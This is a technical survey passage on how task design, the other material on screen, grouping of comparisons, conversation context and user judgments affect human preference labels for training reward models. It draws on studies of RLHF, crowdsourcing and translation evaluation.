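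The differences in classifier accuracy were modest, at three points for offensive language and just over two for hate speech. No classifier did best on test labels from its own design, as would be expected if each had learned a standard distinct to that design. Accuracy depended more on which design the test labels came from. Classifiers for offensive language did worse than average on labels from the single screen, while classifiers for hate speech did best on them. Classifiers for offensive language also did worse on test labels from design D, where the offensive-language question came in the second half of the work, than on those from design E. Fatigue could explain this, but Kern and colleagues did not test for it. Classifiers also seemed to learn hate speech more slowly from design E's labels, though that result comes from one training run at each sample size.

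Comparing the classifiers' predictions helps separate systematic differences between designs from random label error. Kern and colleagues took the majority label for each tweet under each design and measured agreement between designs with Krippendorff's alpha, which ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. These figures reflect both design effects and random error, because majority votes by three people would differ somewhat even under identical designs. The classifiers' predictions agreed more, with alphas of 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech, probably because training averaged out much of the random error.

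For offensive language, classifiers from designs B to E agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but the single-screen classifier agreed with them at only 0.68 to 0.75. The single screen had introduced a systematic difference that the classifier learned. A reward model could learn a similar difference from preference labels.

Kern and colleagues found no clearly superior design and recommend using several in one project. A preference labelling project could do the same by randomly assigning annotators to two or three layouts. An error caused by one layout would then show up as a difference between groups.

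Task design also affects the labels AI annotators give. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 designs, three times each. Repeating a design with the same model gave a median kappa of 0.91, but changing the design lowered it to 0.76. Across the designs that didn't ask for confidence scores, the label rate had a standard deviation of 4.6 points for offensive language and 5.1 for hate speech, compared with 3.3 and 2.7 across the five human designs. The human and AI designs weren't identical, so the sizes are only roughly comparable. Asking both questions together lowered the human rate for offensive language by about six points but raised the models' rate by nearly three, so a pilot with human annotators would have given the wrong direction for the models.

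### Other material on the screen

Adding a third response can change which of the first two an annotator prefers. Suppose response A is accurate but curt, and response B is friendly but contains an error. An annotator might find it hard to choose between them. Now add response C, which is as friendly as B but contains two errors. C is clearly worse than B but hard to compare with A, so B starts to look like the better choice overall. Psychologists call this the decoy effect.

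The decoy effect violates an assumption behind the reward model. When the Bradley-Terry model is extended to three options, the probability of choosing each one is proportional to e^r, where r is its score. The ratio between A and B is then e^(r(A) − r(B)), regardless of the other option. If annotators choose A and B equally often, and adding C draws 10% of choices, the model predicts 45% each for A and B. But if C is a decoy, A might get 35% and B 55%. A reward model trained on those choices would learn that B is better than A, although annotators who saw only those two had no overall preference. Showing two responses at a time prevents a third from acting as a decoy.

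Information about the responses can also affect labels. In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) studied search-engine relevance judging, in which annotators decide whether a document is relevant to a topic. The usual screen showed the document's title and text. Some annotators also saw its age, its length, and an unexplained random number called the "k-Index", none of which helped much in judging relevance.

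Annotators labelled 58% of documents relevant on the usual screen and 59% when the extra fields were complete. When the screen listed those fields as "unknown", the rate fell to 44%, even though the full document was still there. In preference labelling, a blank field beside one response could likewise count against it. If only some responses have source links or a stated confidence, hiding the field for all of them is safer than showing it as missing.

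Eickhoff also showed annotators a made-up count of how many of ten previous people had found a document relevant. The higher the count, the more likely annotators were to label the document relevant, whether or not it was. Projects that show annotators an earlier label or a language model's suggestion risk repeating its mistakes. Their annotators' labels are also no longer independent, so inter-annotator agreement loses its meaning.

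### Reading order

An annotator who forms a view early may not change it enough after seeing better evidence. Eickhoff tested this by splitting the relevance task into two steps. Annotators first saw only the topic and the three uninformative fields, and had to guess whether the document was relevant. They then saw the document and could change their answer.

The first guesses matched the official label 49% of the time, as expected from pure chance. After reading the document, annotators reached 67%. Others who saw everything at once reached 81%, and so did those who read the document first and saw the extra fields afterwards. If annotators had either kept their guess or judged the document afresh, the 67% would mean that they kept the guess for about 44% of documents:

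0.44 × 0.49 + 0.56 × 0.81 ≈ 0.67

This is a large effect, but the task required people to commit to a judgment before they had any useful information. Annotators who read one response before another haven't recorded a verdict when they reach the second, so they may change their minds more easily.

Reading order is harder to choose when annotators are judging summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarisation model on human preferences in 2020, annotators had to consider a source post as well as the summaries. People who read the post first can check accuracy, but they may fill in gaps from what they already know, so that a garbled summary seems clear. Reading the summaries first shows whether each makes sense on its own, which is how most readers will see it, but a fluent, inaccurate summary may then impress annotators before they can check it against the post.

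A designer could get some of both benefits by having annotators write down what they understand from each summary before they see the post, and asking for a preference only after they have read it. The notes would show whether each summary was clear without making the annotator pick a winner early. Writing them would take time and might still make people more attached to their first reading.

### Changing the question to change the answer

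Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the screen to influence annotators, which most designers try to avoid. They wanted people's choices to fit the rule that a learning algorithm assumes. Their subjects compared short paths in a simple computer game, in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one point for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal.

People can reasonably compare such paths in at least two ways. They can add up the points along each path, which is the usual assumption in RLHF, or they can judge how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible ones, which researchers call regret. A path that picks up coins while heading away from the goal can earn more points than another path even though the driver made worse decisions.

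The researchers tested three interventions. In the first, they displayed each path's points or regret on the screen without telling people to use it. In the second, they trained people to calculate either points or regret and choose accordingly. In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" For each intervention, they checked whether people's choices fitted the intended rule better than a control group's did.

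| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards points | Shift towards better decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figure | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people to use the rule | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train them, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No clear change |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

The shifts usually helped the algorithm learn a reward function that led to good play, but in the original game the algorithm did worse when people were trained to count points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out, which would explain the failed transfer.

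The evidence for rewording is weak. The significance tests treat individual choices as the data, but choices by the same person aren't independent, so with nine people per group the p-values make the results look more certain than they are. In a further version of the game, with random teleportation, the researchers asked a group of ten "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider where each path was likely to lead, but the choices moved significantly towards the regret rule instead.

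These methods may shape the preferences they are meant to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their underlying goals, not the goals themselves. That defence works in the game because the researchers taught everyone the point values and could check what the algorithm learned against them. Nobody has such a list for an annotator's view of a good answer, so if a new question changes the labels, the developer can't tell whether annotators are expressing an existing preference more clearly or forming a different one. The teleportation result adds a practical worry, since the designers didn't predict which way their question would push people.

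The specific rules in the experiment also matter less for ordinary preference labels. They differ when people judge a sequence of decisions, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models treats a response as a single step, where the difference largely disappears. The rules could differ again when annotators judge long conversations or the work of software agents.

Some steering is unavoidable, because any guideline that defines a good response also changes the labels. Even telling annotators what the labels are for can change them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes set aside their own judgment to teach it the behaviour they thought it should have. A developer who wants a model to follow a written standard needs to steer annotators towards that standard. But if the labels are supposed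 to show what users want, the same steering biases them, and asking a separate group only "Which do you prefer?" would help estimate the size of the bias.

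## Grouping comparisons by prompt or topic

A developer has to decide which comparisons each annotator gets and in what order. An annotator might compare many responses to a single prompt, such as six summaries of one court ruling, or responses to many prompts on one topic, such as forty questions about tenancy law. Alternatively, the software might draw every comparison at random, so that a poem follows a tax question.

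Grouping comparisons mainly saves time. Suppose an annotator needs ten minutes to read a ruling and check its main facts, then two minutes for each comparison. One person can do six comparisons in 22 minutes. Six people doing one comparison each would need 72 minutes in total, because each has to read the ruling. A single annotator also tends to interpret a vague prompt the same way throughout, and so judges the comparisons by a more consistent standard.

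Grouping also has drawbacks. Reading about the same ruling for the sixth time is dull, and responses the annotator has already seen can influence later judgments. If the annotator misunderstood the ruling, all six labels may be wrong for the same reason.

Grouping comparisons by topic also risks letting one annotator's preferences determine the labels for a whole topic. Suppose one of ten annotators strongly prefers cautious answers. If she labels a tenth of the comparisons on every topic, the other nine annotators' labels outnumber hers. If she instead labels all the medical comparisons and nothing else, the reward model will learn to prefer cautious medical answers, even though she still supplies only a tenth of the labels. The model has no information about who labelled each comparison, but it can identify medical prompts from their text. Inter-annotator agreement can't reveal the problem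 because nobody else labelled those comparisons.

A project that groups comparisons can decide separately who judges each item and what that person judges just before it. For example, one annotator could judge every response to a prompt over several days. This would keep the standard fairly steady and weaken carry-over, but it would lose most of the time that grouping saves on reading.

### InstructGPT's rankings

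Ouyang and colleagues grouped responses by prompt when they collected preference labels for InstructGPT, the models they trained with RLHF. Annotators ranked up to nine responses at once, which was faster than comparing pairs on separate screens. But when the researchers shuffled all the resulting comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, learning details of the training examples that didn't help it predict new choices.

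In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight comparisons. Shuffling the comparisons scatters those eight through the dataset, and training updates the model after each one. By the fourth or fifth, the model can reduce its loss by recognising the response, without learning more about what makes a response good. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models tended to overfit after one pass through the data, and shuffling had much the same effect as extra passes.

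They solved this by training on all the comparisons from a prompt as one unit. For K responses, the loss for that unit is

loss = −(1 / C) × Σ log σ(reward margin), where C = K(K − 1)/2

The sum runs over all C comparisons. With nine responses, the model scores each response once, and the software calculates the loss for all 36 pairs from those nine scores, then updates the model once using the average loss. The model therefore learns from all 36 comparisons before it can memorise any of the responses. Scoring each response once also saves a lot of computation. Ouyang and colleagues report much better accuracy on the comparisons they had set aside for validation.

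Lambert points out that averaging also evens out the influence of prompts with different numbers of responses. A prompt with nine responses produces six times as many comparisons as a prompt with four, so without averaging it would have six times the influence on the reward model.

These results concern how to train on labels that already exist. They don't show whether annotators judge better when they see many responses to one prompt. The fix also can't correct an annotator's mistakes. If someone misread the prompt, the average of their 36 comparisons will reflect the misreading.

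### How much information a group contains

Comparisons taken from one ranking are partly redundant. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so the third comparison adds no information. Ranking six responses produces 15 comparisons. Fifteen separate two-way choices could turn out in 32,768 ways, but six responses can be ranked in only 720. The comparisons also share a prompt and one person's understanding of it.

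Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview ten people on one street, who tend to resemble each other more than ten people from across the country. They measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items in each group, and ρ is the average correlation between two items in the same group. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would estimate an average equally precisely. If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and grouping doesn't reduce precision, but if ρ is 1, a whole group provides only as much information as a single item.

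Ranking six responses to each of 1,000 prompts yields 15,000 comparisons, 15 per prompt. If the within-prompt correlation ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2, so these comparisons are about as informative as 2,900 independent ones. The 0.3 is only an assumption. A project can estimate its own ρ, which will depend on the quantity it is averaging, such as how often the longer response wins.

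Adding responses to a prompt soon adds little information. A group of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent comparisons, which is 3.3 when ρ is 0.3. At that value, four ranked responses are worth 2.4 independent comparisons, six are worth 2.9, and nine are worth 3.1. Whether to collect more responses or move on to a new prompt therefore depends on how long the prompt takes to read and check. The following table shows how many independent comparisons an hour's work would be worth if ρ is 0.3 and each response takes one minute to read and rank.

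| Time to read and check the prompt | 2 responses | 4 responses | 6 responses | 9 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 24.0 | 32.0 | 26.6 | 19.8 |
| 5 minutes | 8.6 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 13.4 |
| 20 minutes | 2.7 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

In this example, ranking four responses is better than comparing two, even for short prompts, but ranking nine is never the best choice. Long rankings would look even worse if each added response took longer to place than the one before. The calculation is only a rough guide for training, because the design effect describes the precision of an average and a reward model learns much more than an average.

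Even a small correlation between labels matters in a large group. Suppose one annotator labels all 200 comparisons on a topic, and their personal standard creates a correlation of 0.05 between the labels. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05, or about 11, so the 200 labels are equivalent to about 18 independent ones. If ten annotators label 20 comparisons each, the design effect falls to 1.95, and the 200 labels are equivalent to about 103 independent ones. This is a strong reason to divide each topic among several people.

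### Splitting the test data

Developers test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of its training. If they choose those comparisons at random from a dataset of rankings, nearly every test comparison will come from the same ranking as some of the training comparisons. For example, the model may be trained on A over B and B over C, then tested on A against C. It can get this right just by reusing the high score it learned for A and the low score it learned for C. The test result will therefore overstate how well the model scores responses to new prompts, which is what developers need it for.

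All the comparisons from a prompt should therefore go on the same side of the split. This may not be enough if prompts resemble each other. One of OpenAI's customers might send dozens of variations on the same request, so Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening and took no more than 200 from each customer. They then split the data by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both training and testing. For a dataset built around topics, the equivalent is to hold out whole topics. This is a harder test, and it shows whether the model has learned anything that applies beyond its training topics.

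A project can hold out annotators in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on the labels of four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators in those four groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. If each topic has had only one annotator, holding out a topic also holds out a person, and a drop in accuracy could be due to the new topic or the new annotator.

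Correlation also makes test results less precise than they look. Suppose a reward model gets 70% of 1,500 test comparisons right. Treating the comparisons as independent gives a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. But if they come from 100 prompts with 15 comparisons each, and the model's results on comparisons from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the margin is about 5.3 points. A three-point improvement over an earlier model could then easily be due to chance.

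### Assigning translations to annotators

The best evidence on which raters should judge which items comes from translation. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied how to rank translation systems so that repeating the evaluation would give the same ranking. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation as major or minor, and a formula turned the marks into a score. The data covered 181 documents, with 15 systems translating from English into German and 13 into Chinese. Three translators scored every translation, producing nearly 140,000 scored segments, most of them one sentence long.

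With three sets of scores for everything, the researchers could simulate many smaller evaluations by choosing which translator's score to use for each item. They compared three ways of assigning the work:

- One translator scores every system's version of a document.
- Each translator scores equally many translations from each system, but possibly of different documents.
- Translators get items without any such restriction.

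They judged each method by how often two simulated evaluations agreed, meaning that every statistically significant difference between systems in one evaluation pointed the same way in the other.

Giving one translator all the versions of a document worked best, roughly doubling the success rate for German compared with unrestricted assignment. Balancing each system's output across translators also gave a large improvement, but generally a smaller one. Without restrictions, a lenient translator might happen to get most of one system's output and raise its score. Balancing prevents this, but a translator may be strict only about certain material, such as the style of news reports. That strictness affects all systems equally only if the same person scores all of them on the same document.

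Preference labels should already have much of this benefit, because the same annotator always sees both responses in a comparison. Grouping by prompt could still help when a project uses comparisons to rank several models. Without grouping, an annotator who likes short answers might compare model A with model B, while one who likes long answers compares model A with model C. The translation result applies more directly to ratings of single responses.

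Part of the gain is available without grouping. Riley and colleagues adjusted the scores so that every translator's had the same average and spread. This helped most when the items were not grouped, and for Chinese it could close the gap with grouping. Comparisons have no equivalent adjustment, because a choice between two responses has no scale to correct.

Dividing the work equally among translators gave more stable rankings for German, but Chinese rankings were more stable when a few translators did most of the work. The Chinese translators agreed less than the German ones about individual documents but more about the systems overall, so relying on one Chinese translator gave much the same result as relying on another. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce disagreement over individual items.

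They also recommend collecting one score per item, because rankings were more stable when each document was scored once than when half as many documents were each scored twice. The design effect is another reason to use more prompts and collect fewer labels on each. A preference project that collects only one label per item can't measure inter-annotator agreement, so it should have a second person label at least a small sample.

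Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a method can make rankings more stable, and in that sense more reliable, while making them less accurate. Their simulations reused existing scores, so grouping changed which translators' scores were used but not what a translator had seen before scoring. The results therefore support giving related items to one person, but they do not show that the person should judge them one after another.

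### Effects of the other items in a group

Two studies of LinkedIn comments looked at the effects of judging related items together. Crowdworkers classified each comment as acceptable or inappropriate, a category that included advertising, profanity and bare web links. They saw up to five comments from the same post at once. Nine trained LinkedIn employees labelled some of the comments to provide reference answers, with an average kappa of 0.79.

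Zhuang and Young (2015), in *Leveraging In-Batch Annotation Bias for Crowdsourced Active Learning*, placed the same comment in different groups and compared the labels. Workers marked one comment, a few words with a link to a video, as inappropriate when no other comment in the group had a link and as acceptable when all the others did.

Grouping comments, rather than showing each one alone, made workers less likely to flag an acceptable comment by mistake. It had no significant effect on how many inappropriate comments they caught. The other comments in a group may have served as examples that helped workers apply the rules.

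The mix of comments mattered more. Workers were less likely to catch an inappropriate comment when at least one other comment in the group was inappropriate. When two or more of the others were inappropriate, workers also mistakenly flagged acceptable comments more often. Zhuang and Young suggest that people expect bad comments to be rare and are reluctant to mark several at once. This would explain the misses but not the false alarms, which better fit their other suggestion that people who have given several comments the same label may give it to the next one without checking.

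Zhuang, Parameswaran and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Crowdsourced Batches*, used the same LinkedIn data to model this behaviour and correct for it. In their model, a worker approaches each group in one of two ways:

1. With probability λ, the worker judges each comment on its own merits.
2. Otherwise, the worker ranks the comments from worst to best, decides how many to flag, and flags that many from the top of the list.

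The best fit to the data had a λ of 0.79, so under the model, about a fifth of the judgments came from ranking within the group. More than 60% of the time, workers who were ranking flagged no comments, and about 25% of the time they flagged exactly one. The correction uses these figures to estimate how likely each comment is to be inappropriate, given the labels it received and the groups it appeared in.

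A simple majority vote found fewer than 80% of the inappropriate comments. Requiring a smaller share of votes to flag a comment, with the threshold set using comments with known answers, raised this to about 85%. The full correction reached 87%, and 93% of the comments it flagged were inappropriate. Lowering the threshold therefore gave most of the improvement, but the full correction had a larger advantage when few comments with known answers were available.

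Zhuang and colleagues also tested the methods on artificial data generated from their own model, where majority voting got worse as they added labels. This result depends on the model being right, but it fits the fact that extra annotators can't remove a bias they all share. Varying the groups between annotators should help more, because if each annotator sees a response alongside different ones, much of the influence of those other responses becomes random error.

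These effects may be smaller for comparisons, since a change in the annotator's standard applies to both responses. The LinkedIn results are more relevant to the yes-or-no questions that often accompany a comparison, such as whether a response is harmful or contains a false claim. An annotator who has just flagged three responses may hesitate to flag a fourth, or may flag it too readily.

### The cost of switching tasks

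Randomly mixing comparisons makes annotators switch constantly between prompts or topics, which could slow them down even if it doesn't change their labels. Lasecki, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015) studied task order in crowdwork in *The Effects of Sequence and Delay on Crowd Work*. In a series of studies reported in *Chain Reactions*, Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016) had crowdworkers do small writing tasks in different orders. The workers did simple tasks faster after another task of the same type, and found complex tasks less mentally demanding when the previous task had used the same content.

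For preference labelling, this suggests that the grouping should depend on the kind of effort involved. An annotator making quick judgments of tone would benefit from answering the same question repeatedly, even if the prompts are unrelated. An annotator checking long answers about pension rules would benefit more from staying with pensions. However, Cai and colleagues measured speed and perceived effort in writing tasks, and an annotator can feel comfortable while repeating the same mistake. Familiar content may also help less once the annotator knows it well enough to stop reading closely.

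### Choosing a grouping

None of these experiments compared topic grouping with random mixing for language-model responses and then trained reward models on both sets of labels. Arguments for either arrangement therefore rely on results from related tasks and on statistical reasoning.

A developer could test the effect of grouping directly with a fairly simple experiment, randomly assigning annotators to judge the same comparisons either grouped by topic or in random order. Each topic would need to be divided among the same number of people in both conditions, because otherwise any difference might come from who judged the topic instead of the order in which they judged it. The developer would train several reward models on each set of labels and test them on new topics, using reference labels from people who had worked in neither condition. Comparing the two methods at equal cost, as well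 as with equal numbers of labels, would be useful because grouping might produce slightly worse labels but many more of them per hour. The test would need many prompts, since 100 prompts leave a margin of error of about five points in the earlier example.

Until someone runs such an experiment, a reasonable rule is to group only as far as annotators share reading or checking. This is a judgment, not an experimental result. For common kinds of task, it would mean the following:

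- For prompts with a long document or facts that take time to check, give one annotator four to six responses to rank, then move to a different prompt.
- For specialist subjects such as medicine or law, let qualified annotators work through short runs of related prompts, but divide every subject among several of them.
- For everyday chat, creative writing and questions of tone, mix the prompts at random. They take little time to read, and personal taste has a large influence on the labels.
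- For yes-or-no questions about harm or accuracy, mix likely violations with ordinary responses, and give each annotator a different mix.
- For ranking several models, have the same annotator judge all the models' responses to a prompt, and spend any spare budget on more prompts.

Replies within a conversation are harder to fit into this scheme, because they already form a group and each depends on what came before. In every case, the project should record each comparison's group, its place in the sequence, and the annotator's identifier. Other annotators could then label a small random sample of comparisons outside their groups to estimate how much the grouping changed the labels.

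## Judging replies inside a conversation or in isolation

Developers can collect labels on a conversation in two ways. In live labelling, the annotator chats with the model, chooses between two or more responses to each message, and continues from the chosen response. In frozen labelling, a different person compares two responses at one point in a finished conversation. That person may see the whole conversation up to that point or only the latest message.

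Leaving out the earlier messages saves reading time but can hide serious mistakes. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy in the first message and asks for a dessert recipe in the third. One response gives a well-written recipe for almond cake, and the other gives a plainer one for lemon tart. An annotator who sees only the third message will probably choose the almond cake.

### How three projects labelled live conversations

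Bai and colleagues collected Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data by having people label replies during live conversations. Meta had annotators write prompts and choose between responses for its chat models (*Llama 2*, 2023). Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded 8,011 live conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*.

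| | Bai and colleagues | *Llama 2* | Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the prompts | Crowdworkers | Annotators | Participants |
| Responses per turn | Two | Two | Up to four in the first turn, then two |
| Label | A choice and its strength | A choice and its strength | A score for each response |
| What continues the conversation | The chosen response | Not specified in the collection procedure | The top-scoring model from the first turn |
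| Average length | About four comparisons | 3.9 turns | 3.4 turns |
| Agreement | 63% between researchers and crowdworkers | Higher when the responses clearly differ | Each person rates their own conversations |

In the helpfulness version of Anthropic's task, crowdworkers asked for help with any text-based task and continued the conversation with the more helpful and honest response, so conversations tended to improve. In the red-teaming version, they tried to provoke harmful responses and continued with the more harmful one, so conversations tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues chose the red-teaming design so that workers could fully trick the models, but came to believe that it made training a model to be both helpful and harmless harder. A likely reason is that later comparisons are often between a bad response and a worse one. They recommend that others who want to train harmless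 models mostly continue conversations with the better response.

Anthropic's dataset also has gaps within conversations. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison in which the worker expressed the weakest available preference, but the worker still had to pick a response to continue. The dataset can therefore omit a weak preference from the second turn but keep the chosen response in the history for the third.

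Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly rounds. Its annotators saw responses from two variants of the model and rated how much better their preferred response was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of choices in the strongest category but only 54.7% in the weakest.

PRISM's participants received no guidelines on what makes a good response. They rated responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. After the first turn, both responses came from the same model, so they were more alike and their scores were closer together. Differences between first-turn and later labels in PRISM may therefore come from this design change rather than from any effect of long conversations.

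Only Anthropic's data have an overall agreement figure, 63%, and it's hard to interpret. It comes from about 320 comparisons in the test set, so the researchers were presumably reading conversations that the crowdworkers had taken part in. Some of the disagreement could come from that difference, and some would have occurred between any two people. In PRISM, participants occasionally opened with nearly the same question. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked some version of whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences still differed when the context was the same.

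### Path dependence

In live labelling, every choice changes what the annotator sees next. If one response asks a clarifying question and the other guesses what the user meant, annotators who choose differently will continue with different conversations. This makes agreement between them very hard to measure after the first turn.

Suppose two annotators start with the same prompt and the same two responses, and the software has already prepared the next message and the next two responses for every possible choice. If the annotators agree on 70% of turns, the chance that they are still in the same conversation is 70% at the second turn, 49% at the third, and 0.7³, or about 34%, at the fourth. By the tenth turn, the most PRISM asked for, it is 4%. Real annotators' conversations would diverge even sooner, because annotators write their own messages and the model generates new responses each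 time.

The conversations that stay together are also unrepresentative. Suppose annotators agree on 90% of turns in half the conversations, where the better response is obvious, and on 50% in the other half. Average agreement is 70%. By the fourth turn, 73% of the easy conversations are still shared, but only 12.5% of the hard ones, so easy conversations make up about 85% of what is left:

0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 ≈ 0.84

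Measured agreement has risen from 70% to 84%, although the annotators are no more consistent than before. To measure agreement at later turns, a developer has to give several people the same conversation history and the same two responses.

Path dependence also affects which responses end up in the data. Language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, so an annotator who keeps choosing long responses will probably see mostly long ones by the fourth turn. The reward model then learns little about whether a short response would have worked at that point. Having other people relabel those comparisons can't fix this, because the language model never generated the short responses.

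Anthropic's reward models were somewhat more accurate on the first turn, but their accuracy was about the same across all later turns, so labels don't seem to become steadily noisier as a conversation goes on. But predictable habits among annotators would produce the same pattern, so this result doesn't replace a test of how often they agree.

### Evidence from translation

Translation researchers have run the closest controlled tests of how context changes judgments. They traditionally had annotators judge single sentences in random order, partly because judging whole documents costs much more. Annotators working this way miss errors that depend on the surrounding text, such as giving the same product two different names.

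Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, compared two English translations of Chinese news articles, one by a professional translator and one by a system that another team had found to be as good as professionals. Professional translators chose the better version or declared a tie, both for isolated sentences and for whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. One group saw the Chinese text and judged accuracy of meaning, while another saw only the English and judged fluency.

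| | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% | 0.14 |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% | 0.13 |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% | 0.13 |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% | 0.32 |

Annotators judging the accuracy of single sentences slightly preferred the machine translation, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they judged whole articles, they preferred the human translation by a statistically significant margin. Agreement between annotators hardly changed, so kappa alone would not have shown that context affected which translation they preferred.

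The low agreement wasn't due to carelessness. Läubli and colleagues planted items in which one translation was mostly scrambled words, and the translators preferred the intact version in all but 6 of 168 cases. But they differed greatly in how often they declared ties. When judging the accuracy of whole articles, one translator declared none and another 15 in 50 articles.

The single-sentence figures come from only two translators per question, because the others had judged articles that overlapped with their sentences. But both translators who supplied the accuracy figures moved towards the human version when judging articles, so the shift isn't just a difference between people. Judging a whole article also adds up many small differences, which could turn a slight preference into a clear one. That might explain part of the fluency result, but not the accuracy result, since the machine was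 slightly ahead on single sentences. Läubli and colleagues also found an error that only context reveals. In one article, the machine gave an app three different names, while the human translator always called it "WeChat Move the Car".

Castilho (2021), in *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project*, measured agreement and effort in two experiments. In the first, professional translators judged either random sentences or whole documents. The results varied by measure, but in one test set some kappas fell below zero. The translators also found whole documents more tiring. On a six-point scale where 6 meant not tiring at all, they scored documents 1.8 and single sentences 3.2. The sample was very small, and one translator admitted being distracted.

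In the second experiment, eight translators judged one sentence at a time, with or without the full document visible. The material was 513 sentences from 14 short documents, divided into two test sets. The table shows Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| | Set 1, alone | Set 1, in document | Set 2, alone | Set 2, in document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of meaning | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
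| Fluency | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Better of two translations | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Whether there is an error | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Type of error | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

In eight of the ten comparisons, agreement was lower when translators could see the document. The task most similar to preference labelling was choosing the better of two translations, where context lowered agreement in one test set and raised it in the other. No translator judged the same sentence both with and without context, so some of these differences may be due to who the translators were.

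The translators preferred having the document. On six-point scales, their average rating for ease of understanding the original text rose from 4.37 to 5.75, and their average rating for ease of recognising accuracy problems rose from 4.12 to 5.25. They also found the work less tiring, unlike in the first experiment. Giving a whole document a single score therefore seems much harder than judging one sentence with the document available.

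In these results, agreement falls while validity probably improves. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, describe a situation that could produce this. Without enough context, an annotator may be unable to tell whether a translation is correct or only possibly correct, and has to decide how to score it. Suppose a sentence about a doctor doesn't give the doctor's sex, and the translation uses "he". Annotators who see only that sentence may all accept the translation. If the document shows that the doctor is a woman, and 80% of annotators notice, agreement between two annotators falls from 100% to 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, while accuracy rises from zero to 80%.

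*Towards Document-Level Human MT Evaluation* (Castilho, 2021) also examines misjudgments of sentences shown out of context. These errors recur when translators see random single sentences, and because translators share them, a majority vote would not remove them.

The almond cake example involves the same kind of error, so frozen labelling should normally show the full history. The translation experiments did not test whether live labelling is better than frozen labelling with the history visible, because the translators read fixed documents and had no influence on what came next. Conversations can also be much longer than the articles in these experiments, and an annotator may skim several thousand words.

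### Users judging responses to their own questions

A person who writes a question knows what they meant by it. Cai and Li argue that this makes users the best judges of responses to their own prompts, especially on subjects that hired annotators don't know. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally collects users' judgments by showing them two responses and letting them choose the one they prefer.

Users can tell whether a response to their own question dealt with the right problem or was pitched at the right level. But people often ask questions because they don't know the answer, so someone asking whether two medicines are safe together may struggle to judge which response is correct. A pharmacist reading the saved conversation would judge correctness more reliably, but would be less reliable on whether the explanation was easy to follow.

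Paid annotators who write their own prompts fall between real users and annotators who judge other people's conversations. Anthropic's crowdworkers and PRISM's participants knew what they had asked, but they may not have needed the answer. Someone who asks for a holiday itinerary only because the task requires a question won't take the trip, so they won't discover that a museum on the itinerary is closed that day.

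The main problem with users is quality control, since a company can't slip golden questions into conversations that users start themselves. Cai and Li's solution is to take the two responses from different models, A and B, and look at how often each user prefers A's:

P(user chooses A) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is the probability that an attentive user prefers A's response, averaged over prompts, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.65, a fully attentive user chooses A 65% of the time, and a user with an η of 0.2 chooses it 53% of the time. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies among users, then how attentive each one is likely to be. The developer trains only on labels from users it identifies as attentive. Cai and Li report that this filtering was effective in their alignment experiments.

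The method needs many choices from each user. Over 20 comparisons, chance typically moves a user's rate by about 11 percentage points, nearly as much as the gap between 53% and 65%. Over 200 comparisons, it moves the rate by about 3.5 points, so most users of the two types could be told apart.

It also needs a value for μ. Cai and Li suggest estimating it from a few tens of labels by engineers or language experts, but 50 labels would leave a margin of error of about 13 points. Too high a value would make attentive users look careless. The ranking of users by attentiveness would stay the same, though, so a developer could still keep the most attentive half without knowing μ precisely.

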